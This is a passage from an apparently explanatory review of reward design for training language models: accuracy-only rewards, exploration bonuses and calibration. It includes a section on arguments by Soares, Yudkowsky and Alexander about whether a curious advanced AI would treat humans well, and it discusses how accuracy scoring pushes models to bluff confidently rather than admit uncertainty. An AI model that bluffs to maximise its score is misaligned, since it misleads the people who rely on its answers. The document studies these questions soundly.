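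The evidence for a real expansion is suggestive at best. If the two models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1 would occur about 22% of the time. Zhai and colleagues also tested both models on 100 mathematics problems without the search tool, where they expected no effect. Each model solved three problems that the other didn't, so sampling variation can produce six disagreements. Combining the original 5 to 1 split with the results for 100 simpler two-search questions, which also split 5 to 1, gives 10 questions gained and 2 lost. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time, but both results come from a single training run.

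Sixty-four failed attempts also don't prove that a problem was beyond the base model. Zhai and colleagues explain the gain as a reweighting of strategies the base model already had, much as the formula predicts. On all five newly solved bridge questions, the base model's first search found the right intermediate name or title, but the model failed to use it properly in a second search. The trained model was better at using the first result in the second search.

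The evidence is stronger for the comparison with imitation. The reward-trained model solved nine bridge questions that the imitation-trained model missed, and the reverse happened only once. Imitation training also removed most of the variety in the model's searches. In 64 attempts at a question, the imitation-trained model averaged 14.7 different search sequences, compared with 40.1 for the base model and 45.5 for the reward-trained model. Accuracy training therefore didn't narrow the range of searches, although nothing in the reward encouraged variety.

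The model with the bonus earned an extra 0.1 whenever it retrieved a set of paragraphs that no other rollout in the same training batch had retrieved. It added one question to the set of solvable bridge questions, while the model trained on task reward alone added four. But a memory conflict on a shared computer cluster stopped the bonus run at step 700 of 1,000. The run with task reward alone had solved only 78 questions at step 850, so it added its last three after the step where the bonus run stopped.

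Zhai and colleagues also gave the bonus for both wrong and correct answers, the design that Punjwani and Goldblum found unstable. The ablation shows that an agent can make gains without a bonus, but not that an agent trained for just as long with a well-designed bonus would have done worse.

### A larger gain, with partial credit

The most striking result in favor of training on accuracy alone comes from *AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). It trained models to turn programming problems in ordinary English into formal specifications, which state precisely which inputs are valid and which outputs are correct. The models wrote them in Lean, a language whose software can check mathematical proofs. *AUXSPEC* first fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter model on worked examples, then applied reinforcement learning with no novelty bonus.

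With 256 attempts at each of 300 test problems, the final model solved 96.3% and its fine-tuned starting model 85.7%:

| Outcome within 256 attempts | Problems |
|---|---|
| Both models solved it | 256 |
| Only the RL model solved it | 33 |
| Only the starting model solved it | 1 |
| Neither solved it | 10 |

A split of 33 to 1 is far too uneven to be chance. The RL model also solved 88.2% of the problems within eight attempts, more than the starting model solved in 256. The starting model was still improving, by 2.7 points over the last doubling of attempts, so it would probably solve some of the 33 with more attempts, but a model that needs thousands of attempts to find an answer is of little use to someone who can run only eight.

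The result is weaker evidence for a right-or-wrong reward, because Wang and colleagues gave partial credit. A specification that failed to compile usually earned 0.1, one that compiled but failed its tests earned 0.2, and one that passed the tests but fell short in a final quality review earned 0.4. Only a specification that passed every stage could earn 1. In 37% of the groups of specification attempts, no attempt passed every stage. The model would have learned nothing from those groups under a right-or-wrong reward, but partial credit produced different scores within 88% of them. Wang and colleagues also drew 40% of each training batch from repair tasks, in which the model had to fix earlier failures.

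Partial credit still measures progress towards a correct answer, so the result broadly fits the accuracy-only view. It suggests that developers can sometimes solve the problem of all-wrong groups by grading failures more finely instead of rewarding novelty. This only works on tasks with meaningful intermediate stages. A wrong final answer to a mathematics problem often doesn't show how close the reasoning came.

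The test also used the same acceptance criteria as the training, including judgements by other language models, so the RL model may have partly learned what those models tend to accept. Two members of the team reviewed 100 specifications that had passed and found 90 correct. With test cases in the prompt, the model's single-attempt accuracy rose from 57.3% to 91.9% on a separate benchmark that scores specifications against human-written references. Most of the improvement therefore seems genuine, although that benchmark did not measure coverage over many attempts.

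### Curiosity as a means and as a goal

These experiments are about performance, but a bonus might also affect what kind of system training produces. In *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares distinguishes three things people mean by curiosity: a pleasure that humans value for its own sake, a drive that evolution gave them, and a set of useful behaviours such as noticing surprises and investigating them. A capable AI would probably need the behaviours, but that doesn't mean it would need the drive or value discovery for its own sake.

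Soares compares this with survival. A robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid trucks even if it doesn't fear death, because it can't fetch the coffee if a truck destroys it. Similarly, an agent can investigate a surprise because the explanation may help with its task.

*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an agent can learn from experience that certain kinds of oddity occasionally lead to useful discoveries, and set aside some effort for them when checking is easy. This is its reply to the objection that an agent calculating expected benefit might walk past things with no foreseeable use, such as an odd patch of soil that turns out to hide treasure. The agent would still explore only for the expected benefit, and would stop when the benefit no longer justified the effort.

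A curiosity drive, by contrast, would be a separate goal that could compete with the AI's other goals. The 65% search in the earlier example shows this conflict on a small scale, because the bonus makes the search worth running even though it can't improve the answer. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an advanced AI without such a drive wouldn't choose to add one, because satisfying it would take time from whatever the AI already wanted.

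An exploration bonus is a number used in training, and it may give the finished system better search habits without making it curious. But the supplement acknowledges that an AI rewarded early on for exploring might develop instincts and desires about information. Neither training experiment tested for this.

When Elon Musk announced plans for his AI company xAI in July 2023, he argued that a "maximally curious" AI would be "pro-humanity" because humanity is "much more interesting than not humanity", Fortune (2023) reported. In a transcript on Readwise, he also says that the AI should try to minimise the error between what it believes and what is true.

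In his Astral Codex Ten reply, *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, Scott Alexander points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but the flies rarely fare well as a result. An AI that found humans interesting might have a reason to keep some of them around, but interest alone wouldn't make it care whether they flourished. Soares adds that keeping humans around isn't the most efficient way to satisfy a curiosity drive. These objections seem stronger than Musk's argument, which doesn't explain why an AI would treat an interesting subject well. However, all of these arguments are about systems that don't yet exist, and no experiment has tested them.

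A more practical objection is that building a capable system may require a curiosity drive. One commenter on Soares's post accepts that a superintelligent planner could work out when to explore, but asks how a learner gets to that point. Estimating the value of information requires some idea of how it might be useful, and a beginner has little idea of that. A curiosity reward gives the beginner something to learn from before it can succeed at the task. The failures in *First-Explore, then Exploit* are consistent with this. Even if the objection is right, developers might need the reward only early in training and could remove it later.

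Another commenter disagrees and argues that reward is enough, because exploration will emerge where it increases reward and not otherwise. Animals need curiosity partly because each one has to learn about the world from scratch in a single lifetime. AI systems can copy what other systems have learned, pool the experience of many agents and study huge records of human behaviour, including human mistakes. In some robot experiments, agents without a curiosity reward have caught up with agents that had one.

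The argument from capability is therefore weaker for language models than for a robot that starts with random movements. Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has been trained on text about how people investigate problems. Zhai and colleagues' base model tried about 40 different sequences of searches in 64 attempts at a question, so accuracy training had plenty of variety to select from. Accuracy training would have much less variety to select from on a problem where the base model makes the same mistake in nearly every attempt.

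## The case for adding an exploration reward, and how it is computed

Accuracy training can only improve a model using answers it already produces. In *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) argue that this isn't enough, because GRPO makes no progress on problems where nearly every rollout fails. Better-chosen training problems can help, but the researchers think good data is becoming a bottleneck, particularly for complex, open-ended tasks. They also point out that exploration bonuses have helped game-playing and robot agents learn complex behaviour from scratch.

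Accuracy training may also cause trouble on problems that a model does solve, because the model can settle on the first method that works. According to *Reasoning with Exploration* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), models trained only for accuracy converge on narrow habits and lose the incentive to try alternatives, until their performance stalls or declines. If 10% of a model's correct answers use a less common method, 43% of groups of eight correct answers won't include that method. The accuracy reward does nothing to restore a method that becomes less common by chance.

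The loss of variety may also spread from one problem to another. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) counted the different final answers that two models gave during training. On unsolved questions, the models gave fewer different answers than their base models did in the same number of attempts, even though all-wrong groups produce no update. Song and colleagues conclude that becoming more uniform on solved questions makes a model more uniform on unsolved ones too. This weakens the suggestion that developers could just sample more rollouts, since extra attempts help less if they mostly repeat the same wrong answer.

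### Eight correct answers, one of them different

Suppose eight rollouts all solve a problem, seven by method A and one by method B. Under an accuracy objective every answer scores 1, so every advantage is zero and GRPO makes no update. Now add a bonus of 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of answers in the group that use the same method. Each A answer earns 0.5/√7 ≈ 0.19 and the B answer earns 0.5/√1 = 0.5, for total rewards of 1.19 and 1.5. Training now favours B, but how strongly depends on where the bonus enters the calculation:

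| Calculation | Advantage of each A answer | Advantage of the B answer |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0 | 0 |
| Bonus added to the reward, then GRPO's usual steps | −0.38 | +2.65 |
| Same, without dividing by the standard deviation | −0.04 | +0.27 |
| Bonus added to the finished advantage | +0.19 | +0.50 |

With GRPO's usual steps, the seven correct A answers get the same advantage as wrong answers in a group with a single success. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the bonus's weight, as it does in all-wrong groups. Leaving out the division keeps the update small. In the last row, all eight advantages are positive, but B still becomes more likely relative to A because its advantage is larger and the probabilities must add up to 1.

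If training reaches a point where four answers use each method, every answer earns 0.25 and the bonus no longer favours either one.

The example assumes there is a way to tell method A from method B. That is easy when an agent moves among a hundred numbered locations, but much harder when the methods are pages of mathematical reasoning.

### Six kinds of bonus

Most exploration bonuses come from research on simulated agents and robots. At each step, the agent is in a state s, takes an action a and arrives in a new state s′.

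The simplest bonus counts visits. If N(s) is the number of times the agent has been in state s, a common choice is

**bonus = 1 / √N(s)**

The reward for the Nth visit to a state is 1/√N because the error in an average of N observations shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The reward is 1 for the first visit, 0.5 for the fourth and 0.1 for the hundredth. The agent therefore seeks out rarely visited states, and its incentive to return to them shrinks with each visit. Counting stops being useful when states almost never repeat exactly, as with camera images.

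An exploration reward based on prediction error works even when situations never repeat exactly. Schmidhuber (1991), in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*, proposed rewarding an agent whenever the outcome differs from what its model of the world predicted. The agent seeks out situations it predicts badly. As its predictions there improve, the reward shrinks, and the agent gets "bored" and moves on.

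Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, adapted this idea to agents that see only images. If an agent had to predict every pixel, it could earn rewards for watching details that have nothing to do with its actions. Pathak and colleagues therefore use a network to turn each image into a list of numbers, φ(s), called features. The network learns these features by working out, from two successive images, which action the agent took between them. Details that don't help with this, such as clouds drifting across the background of a game, tend to drop out. A second network predicts the next features from the current features and the action, and the reward is its error:

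**bonus = (η/2) × ‖predicted φ(s′) − actual φ(s′)‖²**

Here η sets the scale, and the double bars stand for the distance between the two lists. The 2022 survey *From Psychological Curiosity to Artificial Curiosity* reports that agents with this bonus learned to play Super Mario Bros. and the shooting game VizDoom even without any reward from the games.

Random network distillation doesn't predict the future at all. In this method, which Burda, Edwards and colleagues introduced in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), a network f with fixed random weights turns each state into an arbitrary code. The agent trains a second network, g, to reproduce the codes of the states it visits:

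**bonus = ‖g(s) − f(s)‖²**

The second network becomes accurate on states it has seen often and on similar ones, so its error works like a visit count even when states never repeat exactly. *HAC Explore* (2021) describes its results as state of the art on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which random play almost never scores.

The raw errors have no natural scale, so developers usually adjust them. *Spatial Graph Attention and Curiosity-driven Policy for Antiviral Drug Discovery* (2021) uses the method to search for drug molecules. It subtracts a running average from each error, divides by the running standard deviation and limits the result to a fixed range. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) addresses inconsistency in the bonus by drawing the target codes from a normal distribution instead of keeping them fixed.

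A disagreement bonus uses several predictors and rewards the agent where their predictions differ. With M predictors and an average prediction f̄, it is the variance

**bonus = (1/M) × sum over predictors of ‖f_m(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖²**

The predictors disagree in unfamiliar situations because they have seen little data from them. With enough data, their predictions converge, even if the outcome is random. Five predictors that have each seen thousands of flips of a fair coin will all give heads a probability of about 50%, so the agent gets almost no exploration reward for watching more flips.

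Learning progress is another way to avoid rewarding randomness. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, replaced the error with the fall in error:

**bonus = expected error before learning from an observation − expected error afterwards**

Suppose an agent's error on a task falls from 0.8 to 0.4, then to 0.2 and 0.1. A prediction-error bonus would be 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 on the four attempts. A learning-progress bonus would be 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 for the three improvements, and zero on a task where the error stayed at 0.8. An agent rewarded for learning progress tends to learn easy things before hard ones, because its errors fall fastest on the easy ones.

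Schmidhuber tested the method in an artificial world with 100 states that reacted to the agent in partly random ways. The error in predicting the non-random reactions fell up to ten times faster than when the agent explored at random. The agent concentrated on states where its predictions could still improve, while random search wasted time on the others.

Policy entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probabilities. For a language model choosing its next token, it is

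**H = −sum over tokens of p × ln p**

where p is a token's probability. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, a 90–10 split gives 0.33, and a 99–1 split gives 0.06. Adding H to the training objective remains a common remedy for entropy collapse, the loss of variety in a model's outputs during training. *Rubric Curriculum RL* uses a different remedy for creative writing, adding a new judging criterion every 100 training steps so that no single style stays optimal for long.

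### How six exploration rewards compared in simulation

Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025), in *Merits of Curiosity*, compared six exploration rewards in simulated worlds. In the main experiments each world had 100 states, arranged in rooms and corridors, and the agents received no reward except the one under study:

- Novelty is higher the less often the agent has visited the new state. The formula is −ln(share of visits), with a small correction for states the agent has never seen.
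- Surprise is −ln(probability the agent gave to the move that occurred).
- Information gain measures how much the agent's estimated probabilities change after the move. It is a form of learning progress.
- Empowerment is high in states where the available actions have many different, predictable outcomes.
- The maximum occupancy principle combines surprise with a reward for varied actions.
- Successor-predecessor exploration rewards the agent for reaching states that are hard to reach from elsewhere.

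Gruaz and colleagues scored the agents on how many states they discovered, how accurately they learned where each action leads, and how evenly they visited the states. They repeated the comparison in 135 other types of world. Information gain was generally the best reward for discovering states and learning where actions lead, and novelty was the best for visiting states evenly.

But the ranking could reverse with the layout of the states. Novelty was among the best rewards for discovery when most of the states formed a single line, but among the worst when the same states formed a branching tree. Agents seeking novelty sometimes missed whole branches because they chose a familiar action that led to a rarely visited state over an action they had never tried.

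Other worlds contained a "sink", a room that is easy to enter and hard to leave. In these worlds, agents rewarded for novelty were better at discovering states than agents rewarded for information gain. The agents rewarded for information gain tried every available action, and many of those actions sent them back to the sink.

Empowerment did badly throughout. An agent doesn't yet know what its actions do in a new region, so it estimates low empowerment there and stays away. Gruaz and colleagues note that researchers designed empowerment for gaining control over a known environment, not for exploring an unknown one.

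An equal mix of novelty and information gain came close to the best result on all three scores in every type of world. The pattern was similar when Gruaz and colleagues hid an ordinary reward in the world. Information gain worked best if the reward was there from the start, or if it appeared later and the agent learned its location. Novelty worked best if the reward appeared later without announcement, because the agent had to keep checking everywhere.

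These agents had perfect memories and planned their moves with an explicit model of the world. That makes it easier to attribute the differences to the rewards, but the rewards might rank differently in a neural network that forgets and generalises. The study still gives developers a good reason not to assume that a bonus that works in one setting will work in another.

### Carrying the bonuses over to language models

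Visit counts are hard to apply to text. A language model rarely writes the same long solution twice, so nearly every solution would have a count of one and look equally new. Prediction error and random network distillation can handle many states, but Tuyls and colleagues point out that both need additional networks, which complicates training large models. Recent methods therefore try to compute the bonus from something the model already produces.

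Several of these methods come from company laboratories. Song and colleagues worked at FAIR, Meta's AI lab, and most of Tuyls's co-authors were at Microsoft Research. Their papers report experiments that trained models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and don't describe how either company trains its commercial models. DeepSeek reported no exploration bonus for R1-Zero.

Cheng and colleagues start from token entropy. They found that it was higher at words that connect steps of reasoning, such as "first", "because" and "however", and in sentences where the model checks its own work. It was also higher in sentences unlike anything the base model had written. Their method adds an entropy term to each token's advantage A:

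**new advantage = A + min(α × H, |A| / κ)**

They set α to 0.4 for GRPO and κ to 2. In a group where two of eight answers are correct, the added term raises the advantage of a token chosen from two equally likely options (an entropy of 0.69) from 1.73 to 2.01 in a correct answer and from −0.58 to −0.30 in a wrong one. Because the term is capped at half the size of the original advantage, it can never turn a penalty into a reward.

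An ordinary entropy bonus pushes probabilities towards an even split. This term instead strengthens the update on whichever uncertain token the model chose in a successful answer, which makes that token more likely and lowers the entropy there. Cheng and colleagues see this as an advantage because the term fades as the model becomes confident. But the limit also makes the term zero when A is zero, so the method adds nothing to plain GRPO for groups that are all correct or all wrong.

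Song and colleagues keep the visit count but apply it to final answers instead of whole texts. Even after many attempts, their base models averaged fewer than 50 different answers per question, which is few enough to count. If the model has given answer a to question x a total of N times during training, the bonus is

**bonus = min(1, 1/√N(x, a))**

To prevent the model from exploiting the bonus, they exclude the final answer's tokens from the policy update and train only on the reasoning that leads to it.

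Song and colleagues analyze a simplified mathematical setting in which many possible lines of reasoning lead to a much smaller number of answers, m. They show that learning can still be as slow as trying each line of reasoning separately, unless what the model learns from one line carries over to others with the same answer. If it does, the expected reward lost over T attempts grows no faster than √(m × T × log T), which depends on the number of answers rather than the number of lines of reasoning.

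The plain bonus helped models solve more training questions but didn't reliably improve their test results. Song and colleagues suspect that it sends the model back to wrong answers too often. In mathematics a wrong answer stays wrong, so the model learns nothing by repeating it. Subtracting a constant from the bonus worked better. With a constant of 0.5, the bonus is positive until an answer's fourth appearance and negative after that. Once the model has mastered a question, however, this would penalise the correct answer for being common. Song and colleagues therefore drop the bonus whenever every answer in a group is correct.

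Another version ignores the past and penalises repetition within the current group:

**bonus = −(number of other answers in the group that match) / (group size)**

If six of eight answers are "12" and the others are "15" and "7", each "12" gets −5/8 and the other two get 0. On unsolved questions, a model trained with this penalty gave an average of 5.4 different answers in a group of eight, compared with 4.8 for GRPO and 4.9 for the version with a constant. A model rewarded for answers it has rarely given before might still give the same rare answer eight times in one group, while a model penalized only for repetition within a group could keep giving the same eight wrong answers in every group.

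Counting final answers can't distinguish methods A and B in the earlier example, since both reach the same answer. Tuyls and colleagues instead compare the model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers that it computes internally as it processes each token. They average these over the whole response and shorten the result to a list h of 512 numbers. The bonus is

**bonus = hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, where Σ = λI + sum of hⱼhⱼᵀ**

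The matrix Σ records the directions of the answers' vectors, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The bonus is large if h points in a direction that few answers share.

In the eight-answer example, suppose all the lists have length 1, λ is 1, and the lists for A and B are at right angles. Each A answer then gets a bonus of 1/(1 + 7) ≈ 0.13, and the B answer gets 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. The formula therefore behaves like a visit count, but it also accounts for similarity. If the cosine similarity between A's and B's lists is instead 0.8 (where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle), B's bonus drops to 0.31.

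Tuyls and colleagues first tested this measure without training. They had a model write a large pool of answers, used the bonus to select a varied subset, and counted how many answers they had to check before finding a correct one. For a 14-billion-parameter model, selecting with the bonus was over 50% more efficient than selecting at random on four benchmarks in mathematics and code. In an experiment with computer-generated proteins, the bonus reduced the average number of checks from 240.3 to 6.7. Other software judged whether the proteins were plausible, and nobody made them in a laboratory.

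The bonus was less useful when the underlying representation or the text was poor. The weakest models gained nothing or got worse. The bonus also didn't help with answers sampled at a high temperature. Tuyls and colleagues attribute this to incoherent text that looks novel without being correct.

In training, they add the bonus to the rewards of both right and wrong answers. This gives a signal even when every answer is wrong, which supporters of exploration rewards want on unsolved problems. Training with this design became unstable for Punjwani and Goldblum but succeeded for Tuyls and colleagues, so the instability may depend on the type and scale of the bonus.

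### Rewarding novelty only among correct answers

Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, take the same precaution as Punjwani and Goldblum and give the bonus only to correct answers. A separate small language model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For a correct answer,

**bonus = 1 − highest cosine similarity to any comparison answer**

Each answer is compared with the others in its group and with recent correct answers to the same problem. In the eight-answer example, if the A answers have similarities of 0.95 to one another and B's highest similarity to any of them is 0.60, each A answer earns 0.05 and B earns 0.40.

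Hu and colleagues add this bonus after GRPO calculates the advantages, as in the last row of the earlier table. Adding it beforehand would change the group's mean and standard deviation, and could shrink the difference between right and wrong answers. Adding it afterwards preserves that difference and gives the weight a fixed meaning. A correct answer also never gets a negative advantage just for being conventional.

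The bonus's weight still has a large effect on accuracy. In their tests on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 48.0% without the bonus, 52.0% with a weight of 1 and 41.6% with a weight of 5. The choice of novelty measure had a smaller effect. A bonus for new four-word sequences gave 51.0%, and one based on surprise, as measured by the model itself, gave 49.4%. The team ran these comparisons on the same benchmarks as its main results, so the advantage of the chosen settings may be partly due to chance.

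The full method also added considerable computing time, about 328 seconds per training step, of which the embedding-based bonus took about 200. *ExTra* generated only slightly more rollouts than GRPO, but GRPO would have trained for longer if both had been given equal computing time.

The bonus can't help groups with no correct answers, so Hu and colleagues use a different mechanism for them, one that doesn't reward novelty. They cut the failed attempts into partial solutions and calculate the average token entropy of each. The model then restarts from the partial solution with the lowest entropy, on the theory that it is less uncertain when its reasoning is coherent.

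Starting from a good partial solution can save many attempts. For example, a model might solve a problem once in 100 attempts from scratch but once in 20 from a particular partial solution. At least one partial solution of a given length must be at least as good as starting from scratch, because the success rate from scratch is an average over all of them. It is hard to find a good one without knowing the answer.

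To see whether entropy helps, Hu and colleagues took 600 partial solutions to 22 problems and had the model finish each one 16 times. Lower entropy went with a higher success rate. The correlation was only −0.23, but that was stronger than for any of the 20 other measures they tried, including some that used the correct answer. They chose problems that the model had solved at least once in 32 attempts, so the experiment supports restarting on problems the model solves occasionally but gives no evidence about problems it never solves.

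## Confident errors, and the case for rewarding honest confidence

No matter how well a model explores, it won't be able to answer some questions, and its most useful response to those is to express uncertainty. An accuracy reward doesn't encourage this. If the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right, giving that answer earns an average reward of 0.3, while "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing therefore has a higher expected reward whenever the answer has any chance of being right.

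Because of this difference, GRPO discourages abstaining. If "I don't know" replaced one of the wrong answers in the earlier group of eight with two right answers, it would get the same advantage as a wrong answer, −0.58, while the seven guesses would average +0.08.

### Scoring that makes "I don't know" worthwhile

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this incentive makes hallucinations (plausible but false statements) persist. They say hallucinations originate in pretraining, when a model learns to imitate text. If the model can't distinguish some false statements from facts, it will produce some of them, just as a classifier makes mistakes on cases it can't separate. Later training could teach the model to express uncertainty, but most benchmarks give no credit for that, and developers optimise their models to score well on benchmarks. The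 researchers therefore want to change how the leading benchmarks are scored instead of adding more tests for hallucination.

The proposed rule puts a confidence threshold in the instructions. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses c points. With a chance p of being right, answering pays only if p − (1 − p) × c is above zero, so for a threshold of t the penalty has to be

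**c = t / (1 − t)**

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 30% | Expected score at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −1.8 | +0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

The penalty for a wrong answer has to match the confidence threshold. A 2025 blog post about the proposal, also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gives the example of a 75% threshold with a penalty of 2. With that penalty, answering breaks even at 67% confidence, so a model that is 70% sure would gain by ignoring the instruction and answering.

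In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the paper, co-author Vempala calls the work "entirely theoretical". The paper explains why accuracy scoring should encourage bluffing, but it doesn't measure how much of real models' overconfidence comes from that scoring. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to another possible cause, training on human preferences, because people often rate confident, fluent answers above hedged ones. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) also cites a proof that no language model can avoid hallucination on every input, which would leave disclosure as the realistic goal. The same review cites evidence that larger models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty, so a reward for honesty could build on those signals.

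### What accuracy training did to one model's confidence

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, with GRPO on mathematics problems. The model's mean confidence, computed from token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so the trained model was almost equally confident in everything it wrote.

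Their headline calibration result is a rise from 0.312 to 0.362 in positive calibration error, a version of ECE that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. Ordinary ECE went the other way. The paper describes the experiment as a test on AIME 2024, but the two figures match its averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Measure | Token probabilities, before | Token probabilities, after | Written confidence, before | Written confidence, after |
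|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% | 46.4% | 57.4% |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.311 | 0.248 | 0.435 | 0.372 |
| Positive calibration error (lower is better) | 0.312 | 0.362 | 0.426 | 0.363 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.796 | 0.749 | 0.609 | 0.532 |

ECE fell because accuracy rose closer to the model's confidence, which was already too high. The positive calibration error is harder to interpret. Under the paper's formula it is a part of ECE and can't be larger than ECE, but the value after training is larger. Perhaps the team averaged it over only the overconfident answers. The positive calibration error also fell when the model wrote its confidence as a number.

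AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was the only metric that got worse for both kinds of confidence. After training, the model's written confidence separated them barely better than chance. The model made fewer errors, but its confidence became a poorer guide to which answers were wrong, so "accuracy training worsens calibration" is too simple a summary of this experiment.

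Ma and colleagues suggest that confident errors arise because an accuracy reward lets the model put all its probability on one solution to each training problem. The model remains just as certain on similar problems, where a small change can make the same approach wrong. Their claim that every optimal policy collapses in this way is too strong, since a policy that keeps several correct solutions earns the same reward.

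### A curiosity bonus aimed at confident errors

Supporters of exploration rewards have a remedy of their own. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, claim that a curiosity bonus can improve calibration as well as exploration. The name stands for Curiosity-Driven Exploration, and several of the researchers worked at Tencent AI Lab. They first tried counting visits by sorting responses into cells according to their embeddings, but most responses landed in the same few cells. They turned instead to perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the model finds its own text:

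**B = −(1/T) × sum over tokens of ln(probability of the token)**

T is the number of tokens, and B is, strictly speaking, the logarithm of perplexity. If the model typically gives its chosen tokens a probability of 90%, B is about 0.1. At 74% it is about 0.3. The total reward is

**r + ω × min(|r| / κ, α × B)**

where r is the ordinary reward, +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one in the paper's proof. The researchers set κ to 3 and α to 1. With ω at 1, the bonus can't exceed a third of a point, so the reward for a wrong answer stays negative however strange the text is. The weight ω falls during training.

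Take a group with two correct answers, one familiar and one unfamiliar, and six wrong ones, three confident and three hesitant:

| Answer | B | Total reward | Advantage without bonus | Advantage with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, familiar | 0.1 | 1.1 | +1.73 | +1.61 |
| Correct, unfamiliar | 0.3 | 1.3 | +1.73 | +1.84 |
| Wrong, confident | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.58 | −0.69 |
| Wrong, hesitant | 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.58 | −0.46 |

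An ordinary entropy bonus can't make these distinctions between individual answers, because at each step it is the same whichever token the model picks.

Dai and colleagues prove a theorem with the same pattern. In relative terms, correct answers with higher perplexity gain more probability than other correct answers, and wrong answers with lower perplexity lose more than other wrong answers. Like Dymetman's formula, the proof uses an idealised update, which multiplies each answer's probability by e^(η × reward), where η is the step size. When two wrong answers are compared, their ordinary rewards cancel and only the difference in bonus remains. With η = 1 and the values above, the ratio of the hesitant wrong answer's probability to the confident one's grows by a factor of e^0.2 ≈ 1.22.

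The theorem compares wrong answers only with other wrong answers. It doesn't imply that the model will make fewer errors, or that its confidence will match its accuracy. The bonus is the same function of perplexity for right and wrong answers, so it discourages confident correct answers as much as confident errors. A well-calibrated model, however, should be confident when it is right. The half of the theorem about errors also depends on scoring them −1. If a wrong answer scores 0, the cap |r|/κ is also 0, and no wrong answer gets a bonus.

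The cap also doesn't stop GRPO from training on novelty alone when every answer in a group is wrong. The most hesitant answers would still get a positive advantage.

### What the bonus achieved

The experiments trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on DAPO-17K, a set of mathematics problems, for 300 steps with eight rollouts per problem. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 48.2% with plain GRPO to 50.6% with the bonus. On AIME 2024, pass@16 rose from 41.9% to 48.5%.

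The second gain looks large, but on AIME's 30 problems it amounts to about two more solved. The paper gives no spread over repeated runs. The results also depended heavily on how the team reduced the bonus during training:

| Training | Average accuracy | AIME 2024 pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without bonus | 48.2% | 41.9% |
| Bonus at constant weight | 48.2% | 39.0% |
| Bonus reduced in a straight line | 48.7% | 40.4% |
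| Bonus reduced along a cosine curve | 49.7% | 44.9% |
| Bonus kept high early, then removed | 50.6% | 48.5% |

Without any decay, the gain in average accuracy disappeared and the policy's entropy kept fluctuating instead of settling. Dai and colleagues conclude that the model needs strong exploration early and none later. That is plausible, but they compared the schedules on the same benchmarks they used for the main result. The four schedules average 49.3%, about one point above plain GRPO, which may be a fairer estimate of what a developer would gain by trying only one schedule.

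GRPO might also explain why removing the bonus outright worked best. When the answers in a group are all wrong or all right, GRPO cancels the bonus's weight, so a gradually shrinking bonus keeps its full effect there until it is almost zero. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

A second version of the method works with PPO, an older algorithm that trains a separate network to predict rewards. The researchers gave that network several output heads, trained each one on a different part of the data, and rewarded the policy where the heads disagreed. Average accuracy rose from 46.5% to 48.6% with 16 heads but barely changed with two. The calibration claim applies only to the perplexity bonus.

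### Did calibration really improve?

The evidence for that claim is a plot of the average perplexity of right and wrong answers, tracked separately during training. With plain GRPO, right answers had lower perplexity at first, but the gap shrank until it vanished, a pattern the paper calls "calibration collapse". With the bonus, the gap lasted throughout training.

The bonus rewards perplexity itself, and the curves come from the training batches. The comparison isn't entirely circular, because the bonus raises perplexity for right and wrong answers alike and so doesn't directly reward a gap between them. But it does keep perplexity higher overall, which could by itself preserve a visible gap on the plot. Suppose wrong answers always have twice the B of right ones. At 0.3 and 0.6, the gap is easy to see, and at 0.01 and 0.02 the curves nearly touch, although B ranks the answers equally well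 in both cases. A ranking measure such as AUROC would settle this, but Dai and colleagues don't report AUROC, ECE or a Brier score.

Perplexity also measures the model's certainty about its wording, which may differ from its certainty about the answer. A model can answer 12 every time but word its solution so differently that each text is improbable. The curves are a reason to test whether the bonus improves calibration on new problems, using stated confidence or agreement between attempts, but they don't yet establish that it reduces confident errors.

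### Paying for an honest number

The third view in the debate holds that developers should reward honest confidence directly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a team at MIT, have the model write a confidence q between 0 and 1 after its answer. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), subtracts a Brier penalty from the correctness score a, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

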